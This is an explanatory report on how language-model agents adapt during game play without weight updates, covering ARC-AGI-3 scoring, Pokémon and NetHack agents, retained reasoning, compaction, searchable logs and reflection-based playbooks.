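# How language-model agents adapt while they play, without retraining

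## What online adaptation is, and the games that test it

A language-model agent plays a game by repeatedly asking a large language model what to do next. Online adaptation is a change in how the agent plays that comes from its own experience during the game, while the model itself stays unchanged. For example, an agent might walk into the same dead end four times, write a note about it, and avoid it on the fifth pass. Researchers study this mostly in video games, because a game can run for thousands of moves and still end in a result that is easy to measure.

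The agent is built around a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Here it is a language model that may also read images. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given input, and they normally don't change afterwards. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything that should influence its answer has to be in the input. The input has a maximum size, called the context window, which is too small to hold thousands of game screens.

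The model becomes an agent once software, called the harness, lets it act repeatedly in an environment and see the results. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into four parts: the system prompt (the standing instructions), sub-agents (separate model calls for special jobs such as battles), skills (saved routines, such as a program that finds a path across a map) and memory. A run is one continuous stretch of play, which ends when the agent stops or the game is reset. A trajectory is the record of what the agent observed and did during a run.

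*Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues, 2026) explains why many agents cannot adapt by retraining the model on what happened in the game. Further training is too slow to help within a single game. The people who run the agent often use the model through a company's interface and have no access to its weights. A working agent's records may also contain material that nobody wants to put into a model permanently.

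### The definition

Write $o_t$ for what the agent observes at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action it takes, $\theta$ for the weights, and $z_t$ for the carried state, meaning everything outside the weights that the agent takes from one step to later ones. Notes belong to $z_t$, and so do saved programs, a summary of earlier play, the current wording of the agent's own instructions, and any old screens that are still in the input. The agent acts by

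$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, z_t).$$

In words: the model with weights $\theta$ turns the observation and the carried state into a probability for each possible action, and the action is a draw from those probabilities. An update rule $U$ then produces the next carried state,

$$z_{t+1} = U(z_t, \tau_t),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the trajectory up to and including the result of $a_t$. Nothing in either line changes $\theta$.

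An update from $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$ is online adaptation if it comes from the agent's own experience during play and changes its later behaviour. The update changes behaviour if $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o, z_{t+1})$ differs from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o, z_t)$ for some observation $o$ of a kind the agent can still encounter. Restoring the old notes should restore the old behaviour.

Sarafian and colleagues use almost the same pair of equations, but add a stage between them where the agent compares what it expected with what it saw. In their example, a door opens when the player steps on a blue tile. Suppose the agent's carried state holds the guess that blue tiles are decoration, and the agent then steps on one by accident and sees the door open. An agent that keeps a program to predict the next screen corrects the faulty rule in that program. Another agent adds a line to its notes. Either agent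 has adapted if it heads for the tile the next time it sees a blue tile and a closed door.

The simplest $U$ appends the latest screen to the history and drops the oldest one when space runs out. Other versions prompt the same model to summarise the game so far, or use a second model call to read the recent trajectory and edit the harness. All of these are automatic, so they are all part of the agent under the definition. Because $z_t$ is an input to $U$, an agent can change how it takes notes as well as the notes themselves.

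Reacting to the current observation is not online adaptation. If the agent sees a wall and turns left, the observation $o_t$ explains the turn without any state carried over from earlier steps. Even clever private reasoning doesn't count if the harness deletes it after the action, because it affects only $a_t$.

The definition also includes bookkeeping. "I have the red key" is information the agent carries forward from experience, and it changes what the agent does at the red door, so it meets the definition, though most people would hesitate to call it learning. "Red keys open red doors" is closer to what they mean by learning, since it applies to doors the agent has not seen yet. The definition does not separate the two, and doing so would be hard in practice because a single line of an agent's notes often holds a position, a rule and part of a plan. It is better to accept that the definition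 is broad and specify what kind of information the agent carried in each result.

The definition also doesn't require play to improve. An agent that writes down a false rule and follows it for three hours has still adapted, though badly. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that is narrower on this point, requiring the agent to modify itself with the explicit aim of improving future performance. It also requires that updates depend on experience, that their effect on behaviour persist, and that the agent have some means of exploring or starting to learn by itself. This report's definition shares the conditions on experience and persistence. One reason to omit the aim of improving is that it is harder to check from outside than a change in behaviour.

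### Cases at the boundary

If someone puts a walkthrough into the harness before play, it is part of the starting state $z_0$, and no adaptation has happened yet. If the agent finds the walkthrough by a web search during the run, its carried state and its play both change, but this doesn't count as adaptation either, because the change comes from the experience of whoever wrote the guide. Anything the agent then works out by trying the guide's advice does count, such as discovering that step six is wrong for this version of the game. A note of a hint from a character inside the game also counts, because the hint is an observation the agent had to play to obtain.

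When a person edits the harness, whether between runs or during a game, the person is doing the adapting. A trajectory still goes in and a better carried state comes out, but a human performs the update $U$. *Continual Harness* (Karten et al.) describes the Gemini Plays Pokémon project, in which people watched the livestream and rewrote instructions and tools. In the later games, the model also built its own tools. Only the model's own edits are online adaptation, so a finished game from that project is evidence of what human and model edits achieved together.

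Prompt optimisation comes closer to online adaptation. A typical method lets the agent play a complete game, has a model study the record, rewrites the instructions, resets the game and tries again. The weights stay fixed, the agent learns from its own experience, and no person needs to step in. But each change takes effect only after a reset, so the agent adapts between runs rather than during one. This matters in practice because an agent in the middle of a long task often cannot start over. Karten and colleagues argue that methods which reset cannot reach failures that appear only deep in a game. That seems too strong, since a trial that gets deep enough will meet them, but each such lesson does require playing again from the beginning.

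Repeated attempts at one game need splitting up, and the literature is not much help with the names. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) distinguishes methods that work within an episode from methods that carry experience across episodes, and files retries of a failed problem under the first heading, because the problem is the same. *EvoTest* (2025) treats learning from one attempt at a game to the next as learning between episodes. What matters for the definition is whether the run continues and whether the carried state survives:

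- An agent that fails a level, restarts that level and keeps its notes is still in the same run. Its notes count as online adaptation.
- If the whole game restarts and the notes survive, the agent has adapted between runs. A playbook of advice that grows from one short game to the next is of this kind. Such results say a good deal about what written lessons can do, and less about recovery in the middle of a game.
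- If every attempt starts from the same $z_0$ and someone keeps the best one, nothing has adapted. That is only a larger number of draws.

The last case is a weight update during play. It changes $\theta$, so it falls outside the definition, even if everything else about it is online. Gao and colleagues include it, and so does *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), which lists reinforcement learning during a task as one way to adapt. Excluding it lets us ask how much an agent can gain from text and programs alone.

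### ARC-AGI-3

A test of online adaptation should give the agent something to find out. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each screen is a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can use some or all of five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves until the agent acts, so it doesn't matter how fast the agent thinks.

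The agent gets no rules and no stated goal. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), it receives one or more grids at each turn, along with the state of the game, its progress through the levels and the list of available actions. The agent must discover what the objects are, what the actions do to them and what finishes a level. The original official instructions opened with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest only explained how to reply.

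ARC Prize also tried to prevent models from simply recalling the answers. The games rely only on a few ideas that any person already has: objects persist, shapes have symmetries, things fall, and some things pursue goals. The designers left out letters, digits and conventions such as green for "go", and they keep the games' informal names private because a name might reveal the goal of the game.

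The levels make this a test of adaptation in particular. Each game has at least six. The first is a tutorial that a player can sometimes finish by luck, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so an agent that forgets what it learned in level 2 will struggle in level 5. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, a little over seven per game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that an agent cannot return to a completed level, because the reset command restarts only the current one. The reset counts as an action, and so does every action in a failed attempt.

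The 135 games fall into three sets. Anyone can play and study the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which it sends to the model's provider under an agreement not to retain the data, though some risk of leakage remains. It reserves the other 55 games, which are fully private, for its competition. A high score on the public set doesn't necessarily show adaptation, and ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on that set by replaying human moves.

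ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set of games is harder. The technical report calls the private games significantly more difficult than the public ones, but the current testing policy says to expect higher scores on the semi-private set than on the public set. The policy is the better guide because it is more recent and ARC Prize uses it to check submissions.

### How the ARC-AGI-3 score works

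The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), compares the number of actions the agent needed with the number a human player needed. Only actions sent to the game count, so an agent can reason, call tools and try ten thousand moves in its own simulation without adding to its total.

For level $l$, let $a_l$ be the agent's number of actions and $h_l$ the human baseline. The score for a completed level is

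$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right),$$

and an unfinished level gets zero. The technical report prints the formula with the square outside the bracket, as $\min(1.15,\ h_l/a_l)^2$, which would let a level reach 1.32. Its own text gives 115% as the maximum, and so does ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. *VISTA* (2026), which reports results from the official scorer, also writes the formula with the square inside. On that reading an agent hits the ceiling once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

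Because of the square, inefficiency is expensive. Twice the human number of actions earns 25%, and ten times earns 1%.

The levels then combine into a score for the game. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. With $n$ levels in the game, of which the agent completes the first $k$,

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

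The first term caps $E$ at the weighted share of levels the agent finished. The second term is the weighted average. The overall score is the unweighted mean of $E$ over all games.

Suppose a game has three levels (fewer than any real one), with human baselines of 20, 40 and 60 actions.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Squared ratio | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
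| 1 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 32 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 60 | 75 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.92 |

The last column adds up to 4.47 and the weights add up to 6, so the game score is 4.47 / 6 = 74.5%. The agent finished everything, so the ceiling is 100% and does not lower the score.

If the agent gets stuck on level 3, the total drops to 2.55 and the score to 42.5%. If it had also scored the maximum of 1.15 on level 1, the weighted average would be 3.45 / 6 = 57.5%, but completing only two of the three levels caps the score at (1 + 2) / 6, so the agent would get 50%.

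If the agent is still slow on level 1 but finishes level 3 in 50 actions, the squared ratio for level 3 is 1.44, the level score is 1.15, and the total is 0.25 + 2.30 + 3.45 = 6.00. The game score is then exactly 100%, even though the agent took twice as many actions as a person on level 1. Under RHAE, an agent can therefore make up for actions used early on to find out how the game works, provided it applies what it learned to the later levels, which carry more weight.

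The official test, however, has a cut-off that could make a slow learner with a good memory look like an agent that learned nothing. According to the technical report, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level at five times the baseline is worth only 4%. That is right for the level itself, but the levels come in order. An agent that would have needed six times the human count to understand level 2 also loses levels 3 onward, where that understanding might have helped.

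A good RHAE score alone does not show that an agent adapted, because a model that guessed the rules correctly from the first screen would score well with no useful change in $z_t$. Showing adaptation requires comparing the same model on the same games with the carried state kept and with it removed or restricted.

### What 100% means

The human baseline comes from paid members of the public who played each game once, with no prior exposure to it. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the players who completed it by number of actions and takes the upper median, which is third place if there were four or five. Until 14 April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player and the maximum score for a level was 1.0 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the rules changed because an unlucky early choice in at least one level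 could rule out the best path, and because under the old maximum a player who beat the baseline on nearly every level could still miss 100% over one weak level. ARC Prize put the net effect of the change at about half a percentage point, so older and newer scores are still closely comparable.

As the worked example shows, an agent can score 100% without matching the median human's efficiency on every level, because a surplus on one level can make up for a shortfall on another. ARC Prize's description of 100% as beating every level at or above that efficiency is therefore not quite accurate. The score is best treated as a reference level that most people do not reach. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

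This is consistent with ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's results table for the public set records 342 plays in total, of which 145, or 42%, were complete solutions. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, while only two of fourteen finished bp35. Players who gave up get zeros for the levels they never completed, and the baseline for those levels includes only the players who completed them. Many of those players are also slower than the median, more or less by definition. So an agent that scores 50% is playing about as well as the average person in the test, and an agent that scores 100% is playing well above that level.

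Current models have reached the top of this scale. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score on the semi-private games was 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another. The model's weights were the same in both cases, but the harnesses differed in what they let it keep from one move to the next.

### Pokémon

A person usually needs a few minutes to play an ARC-AGI-3 game. A Pokémon role-playing game takes many hours, with towns to find, creatures to train and errands whose purpose becomes clear much later. In 2025, several companies' models played part or all of a Pokémon game in public, but the results were nearly impossible to compare because the games and harnesses differed and teams defined a step differently. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these results: Claude took 35,000 actions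 to play a small section of a game, Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406 hours to complete Pokémon Blue, and GPT-5 took 6,470 steps to complete a game.

Their remedy was a competition that measured agents by a common standard. It had one track for battles between agents and another for speedrunning. In the speedrunning track, agents play Pokémon Emerald from the starting village, Littleroot Town, until they beat Roxanne, the first of the gym leaders who guard progress through the game. Fifteen milestones mark the route. The agent sees the screen and a little extra data, such as the health of its creatures, but gets no direct information about puzzles, moving obstacles or the items it holds.

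The organisers rank agents first by the share of milestones reached. Among agents that reach all fifteen, faster ones rank higher, and the number of actions breaks ties. Each time an agent sends button presses to the game counts as one action, so sending "up, up, up, A" together uses one action and four presses.

Ranking teams by time can give quite different results from ranking them by actions, because the game keeps running while the model thinks. The winning team, Heatz, finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds with 1,608 actions, while Deepest came fifth by time but needed only 649 actions. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes. A leaderboard position also need not reflect online adaptation. Heatz had a language model write scripted play for each part of the route, trained neural networks on the scripts, and then improved the networks by reinforcement learning, which is training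 through trial and reward.

The cumulative number of button presses to each milestone is the more useful measure for studying adaptation. *Continual Harness*, a later study by Karten and colleagues of agents that edit their own harness, uses this measure with the competition's milestones. If $B_k$ is the total number of presses when the agent first reaches milestone $k$, each run gives a rising series $B_1, B_2, B_3, \ldots$, and lower values are better. The difference $B_k - B_{k-1}$ is the number of presses the agent took to get from milestone $k-1$ to milestone $k$. The press count is not affected by how quickly the provider's computers respond, which affects time, or by how many presses an agent bundles into one command, which affects the competition's action count.

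A count of button presses has no built-in human baseline, no maximum score and no correction for difficulty. If an agent needs 900 presses for one stretch of a game and 300 for the next, it may have learned something, or the second stretch may just be shorter. The sound comparison is between two agents that play the same stretch of the same game with the same model and starting information, where only one can update its carried state. Each agent needs several runs, because bad luck in battle or a wrong turn in a cave can add hundreds of presses.

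The training data of any large model contains plenty of Pokémon guides, maps and tables of which attack beats which creature. So when an agent writes in its notes that water attacks beat rock creatures, it can be hard to tell whether it learned this in Roxanne's gym or knew it before the game began. Karten and colleagues argue in the competition paper that turning such knowledge into thousands of sensible moves is a different skill from recalling it. The 2025 competition supports their argument, since the models of that time made practically no progress without a harness to supply memory and planning. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only the picture.

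## Remembering the run: history, notes and retained reasoning

The simplest way for an agent to adapt is to keep its past observations and reasoning. The model can draw lessons from them when it next reads them, so no earlier step has to extract those lessons. The carried state $z_t$ is then all or part of this record, and the update rule $U$ determines which part is kept.

Suppose an agent playing a puzzle game steps on a green square on move 30, and a green wall on the far side of the screen disappears. The model reasons privately that squares may remove walls of their own colour, and that the red square in the corner would be worth trying later. Its reply contains only its next move and half a sentence of comment. On move 300, the agent is stuck behind a red wall. Whether it can still use what it learned on move 30 depends on the harness.

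The raw history is the sequence of screens and actions. If all of it is still in the input, the model can compare the screens before and after move 30 and work out the connection again. But an ARC-AGI-3 grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 grids, and a single animated action can return several. The harness has to remove something long before move 300. Truncation drops the oldest messages, whatever they contain, so move 30 disappears. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary, and the green square survives only if the summary mentions it.

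Notes are text that the model chooses to write for its own later use. They take up little space and can be kept after the screens they describe are gone. Their weakness is that the model has to judge what it will need hundreds of moves later.

Retained reasoning is private reasoning that the model can still read at later steps. In the example, it includes the guess about colours and the plan for the red square. Neither appears on any screen, so a harness that deletes private reasoning after each move loses both, even if it keeps every screen.

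The agent can also log every screen and action in a file outside the context window. This preserves the full history, but the agent has to search the file to bring any of it into context, which requires suitable search terms.

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent memory partly by whether it is inside the model, in its weights and temporary internal states, or outside it, in text and databases. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a distinction that is more useful for a long game, between the context a model has accessed, which is what its context window now contains, and the context it can access through tools. The accessed context is limited to between 100,000 and a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), while the accessible context can exceed ten million.

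### OpenAI's two settings

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best verified score by a frontier model on the semi-private games was 0.51%. By July it was 7.78%, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. OpenAI, which developed the model, wondered why it did so badly on small puzzles when it could finish a Pokémon game. The company looked through some of the attempts and saw that the model thought for a long time about each action but made little progress.

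It traced much of the trouble to two features of the official harness. First, the harness discarded all private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Second, the harness truncated the history at 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model also lost its early moves.

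OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its own programming interface. Each request now included the identifier of the previous response, which kept the earlier reasoning available, and compaction replaced truncation. The new limit was 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, which makes little difference because most of the text is grids and each character in a grid becomes one token.

On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one sixth as many output tokens. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, it now finished all six levels. The 7.8% score comes from the semi-private games, so comparing 38.3% with it would make the nearly threefold gain look about fivefold.

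The model wrote less when its reasoning was retained between moves, because it could continue from where it had stopped. Without that reasoning, most of what it wrote was a new interpretation of a game it had already interpreted on the previous move.

Both conditions used the same weights and games, so this is good evidence that the carried state matters. It is weaker evidence about which part matters, because OpenAI describes improvements from each setting but publishes a score only for the two together. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning visible, so deleting it removes information and also puts the model in a situation unlike its training. Some of the 25 points may come from removing that mismatch.

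Some retained reasoning is not a lesson about the game. A model that works out a twelve-move route and forgets it after the first move has to find it again, and may find a different one. Keeping the route helps a great deal, though it doesn't improve the agent's understanding of the game. The broad definition of online adaptation includes this bookkeeping, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the gain comes from it.

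### The same model under two harnesses

ARC Prize now tests models in two ways, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. It gives every model the same minimal interface, which suits comparisons between companies. The Provider Adapter uses whatever context management the company running the model has built, preserving the model's reasoning state and compacting long conversations.

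In September 2026 ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra under both, at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. These are the results on the semi-private games, with the cost of each test to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
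| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score from each column, although those scores come from different effort levels. When both columns use the same effort level, the gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 60 at medium effort.

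Under the Standard harness, the score more than triples from low to max effort. Under the Provider Adapter, effort barely matters, and the differences are too small for me to read anything into 99.9% beating 98.6%. The most likely explanation is that heavy reasoning on each move partly makes up for not remembering the reasoning from earlier moves. A model that keeps its understanding of the game needs much less thought per move than one that has to reconstruct it every time. But the adapter scores are so close to the maximum that harder games might still show a real benefit from effort.

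The costs are also counterintuitive, because the adapter test got cheaper with each increase in effort and the Standard test was cheapest at maximum effort. Presumably, better play ends games sooner, while a confused agent keeps making unproductive moves, which add to the cost. At medium effort, the Standard test cost two and a half times as much as the adapter test and earned well under half the score.

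One result doesn't fit this pattern. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. I suspect that a model with private reasoning switched off does its working in the visible reply, which the harness can carry forward, while at low effort some of that working moves into the private reasoning and is lost. If so, a little private reasoning is worse than none when the harness discards it. The records of a few games at each setting would be enough to check this.

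ARC Prize singles out Astra's notes for their precision and density compared with those of other models. In a game called s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms, the model recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", with a number for each colour. In another game it noted the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. The model could describe a position and a plan compactly, but it still did far worse than when it kept its reasoning.

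The adapter also saved time and tokens. ARC Prize compared runs on the 167 combinations of game and effort level, across the public and semi-private games, that Astra solved under both harnesses. The adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens in total. OpenAI's figure covered only output, but this total also includes input, so it shows that the longer input from retained text did not cancel the saving, at least on games that both versions of the agent could solve.

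With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics, although before the benchmark launched ARC Prize had expected efficiency to still separate AI from humans even after AI could finish the games. This efficiency makes it more plausible that the low Standard scores reflect trouble gaining and retaining that understanding rather than clumsy play afterwards.

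As in OpenAI's experiment, the two harnesses differ in both retained reasoning and compaction, so the table cannot show how much each contributed. ARC Prize also cannot read the reasoning state that the adapter preserves, so it cannot directly check what the model carried from one move to the next.

### The standings in December 2026

ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a Provider Adapter and 70.3% under the Standard harness. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% on the same two setups. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%. The article does not specify which set of games was used, but it was probably the semi-private one. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported in mid-November that Astra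 was the first model to reach 100%.

With an adapter, the benchmark no longer separates the leading models, but with the Standard harness it still does. Gemini is within three points of Astra with an adapter and twenty points behind with the Standard harness. A model's ability to play these games seems fairly distinct from its ability to work from its own notes.

The Standard scores are rising too, with the best going from 62.7% in September to 81.2% three months later. The scores don't show whether newer models write better notes or understand the games faster and so need notes less.

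An agent can also do well without a provider's hidden reasoning state. ARC Prize runs a separate competition on Kaggle, where entries run on limited hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on that competition's public leaderboard with an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card. The agent tests ideas about the rules with short batches of actions. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files that persist across context windows.

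Recording ruled-out ideas matters because an agent whose notes contain only what is true may test the same wrong idea again after each compaction, and each test uses up actions. Frieder credits more than the files. The system also depended on compressing the model to fit the hardware, and one of the selected entries switched to weights from earlier reinforcement learning after six hours of play.

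### Searching a complete record

Notes, truncation and compaction all discard details early, usually because a huge record is hard to use. Fox and colleagues argue that this is too early to choose what to discard, since a detail often turns out to matter only many moves later. Their method, PRO-LONG, keeps the whole record and has the model search it with code.

The underlying agent is a coding agent, a language model that can read and write files and run programs. After every action, the harness appends an entry to a text file, so nobody has to decide what is worth saving. Each entry gives the action number, the level, the attempt, the score, the agent's short statement of its plan, the action, and the resulting board. Before its next batch of moves, the model can search the file for every point where the score changed, or write a short program that extracts each board on which a particular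 object moved. In the green-square example, it could find each time a wall vanished and list the action just before. The file sometimes exceeded 320,000 lines, but the model read only a small part at any time. The instructions for all this take up about 30 lines.

The comparison agent had the same tools and could save any notes, but had no automatic log. Each game allowed at most 500 actions. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without. Across GPT-5.5 and two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, the log added 15.7 to 21.0 points, 18.0 on average. Two of the models in the study came out after the benchmark, so their training data may have included information about the public games. That could inflate their scores both with and without the log.

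The gain varied between games, and the pattern supports the explanation. The log made little difference in games such as sb26 and cd82, where the current board shows nearly everything a player needs. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, the agent scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

Fox and colleagues then removed tools one at a time from the GPT-5.5 agent:

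| Tools for using the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Plus text search | 27.2% |
| Plus Python | 38.3% |
| Plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

An agent with the complete record but no way to search it did about as well as the agent that had Python and its own notes but no record. A complete history therefore helps little until the model can process it. The eleven points that Python adds don't come purely from better retrieval, because Python also lets the agent plan routes and test its ideas about the rules.

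The experiments also give a rough estimate of how much notes help. When the researchers wiped the agent's other files before every call, performance fell from 24.0% to 19.9% without a log, but only from 41.2% to 40.7% with one. Notes seem to have been mostly a substitute for the log. Consistent with this, agents without the log used 30% of their tool calls to write files, compared with under 5% for agents with it.

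With a log, the size of the context window hardly matters either, because the model can look up what a summary omits. When the researchers lowered the threshold for compaction from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the agent with a log scored 44.3%, slightly higher than before but within the range of chance. The agent without a log got steadily worse as the threshold fell.

#### What the log saves

The paper's claim of 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens is a comparison with more elaborate harnesses, not with the plain coding agent. It counts billed tokens, which weight each kind of token by its price. For GPT-5.5 the formula is

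$$B = (I - C) + 6O + 0.1C,$$

where $I$ is all input, $C$ is the part of the input that the provider has cached from an earlier call and charges for at a tenth of the price, and $O$ is output.

On GPT-5.5, the rival was WorldModeler, which has about 600 lines of instructions telling the agent to maintain a program that simulates the game. WorldModeler scored 45.1% in a single playthrough of each game, against PRO-LONG's average of 41.2%, and used 5.8 times as many billed tokens. For the Claude models, the rival was Schema, which also has the agent write a simulator. Taking the better of two attempts at each game, Schema scored 84.4% and PRO-LONG 82.1%, and Schema used 4.2 times as many billed tokens. That ratio counts only the better attempt for each agent, because the Schema team released no logs for the discarded ones. Counting both of PRO-LONG's attempts but only one of Schema's lowers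 the ratio to 2.0.

With 2,000 actions per game instead of 500, Fable 5 averaged 94.6% and cost about $1,500. Rerunning some of the games and keeping the better result raised the average to 97.4% and the total cost to $1,750. Schema's retained runs reached 99.0% and cost $6,447.

Shrinking the context window saved little money. With the 64,000-token threshold, GPT-5.5's input fell from 46.4 to 24.3 million tokens per game, but its bill fell only from 7.1 to 6.9 million. Most of the input it avoided was cached and therefore cheap. It also used more uncached input, at full price, and about twice as much output, which costs six times as much as uncached input.

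*PRO-LONG* appears to have won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper track. Faisal doesn't give the winning paper's title, but names the winners as Alexis Fox and co-authors and describes a complete history that the model searches with code. Fox is the lead author of *PRO-LONG*, and ARC Prize describes that paper's method in nearly the same terms. The winning entry may differ from the published paper, since ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* requires each submission to have a Kaggle program that demonstrates its approach.

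Other developers have already adopted the design. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with a searchable log, over 25 games, and compares it with an official score of 30.16%. The difference can't be attributed to the log alone, because the agent could also run code and wrote 734 scripts. The two scores also probably cover different games, since the public set has 25 games and the official score probably comes from the semi-private set.

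#### From one game to the next

Fox and colleagues also tried the log on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and one game can take more than 10,000 actions. The agent played five games in a row and kept its log from one game to the next. Because each death ends a run, this is adaptation between runs. The score estimates how likely a human player who had reached the same depth and experience level as the agent would be to win.

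In the first game the log gave only a modest advantage. Over five games, GPT-5.6's best result averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For Kimi K3, a model from another developer, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%. The gap between agents with and without the log is evidence of learning, since both had five attempts. The rise over the five games is not evidence by itself, because the best of five attempts is always at least as good as the first, even for an agent that learns nothing. But all five games used the same dungeon, so an agent that looks up where the stairs were last time will get deeper without getting any better at NetHack. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish this from learning how to survive.

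## Lessons written in words

An agent can look up in a log what happened when it stepped on a green square, but it has to work out what that means each time. Many agents therefore write down a conclusion and keep it along with the log.

A lesson that an agent writes down can be a record, a claimed rule or a recommendation. "I stepped on the green square on move 30 and the green wall disappeared" is a record, and anyone with the log can check it. "Squares remove walls of their own colour" is a claimed rule. It goes beyond the log because it also predicts what the red square will do, so it is wrong if the red square does nothing. "At a coloured wall, look for the matching square first" is a recommendation, which is the hardest of the three to check. It can be bad advice even if the rule behind it is true, for instance when there is a quicker way around the wall, and a single win or loss is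 weak evidence for or against it.

A playbook is a text of strategic advice that the agent writes and revises based on its own games. In practice, playbooks usually mix this advice with rules and records. The best-known methods update the playbook only between runs.

### Attempt, reflect, try again

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) sets out a loop that later methods still use as a starting point. A language model attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, often only as pass or fail. In another call, a model reads the trajectory and the score and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead. The environment resets, and the model tries again with the reflection in its input. To save space, the agent keeps at most its last three reflections.

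The main test was AlfWorld, a text game of household chores such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. The agent reflected whenever it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 trials it completed 130 of 134 tasks. A comparison agent with the same number of retries but no reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials.

Two further experiments help show where the benefit came from. On questions that require several Wikipedia passages, a written reflection added 8 percentage points beyond what the agent gained from seeing its last attempt. On 50 hard programming problems, the model solved 60% unaided and 68% when it wrote its own tests and reflected on the failures. With reflections but no tests it solved only 52%, apparently because it couldn't tell which programs already worked and broke some of them by changing them.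 Reflection also failed to help on a simulated shopping site, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials without improvement.

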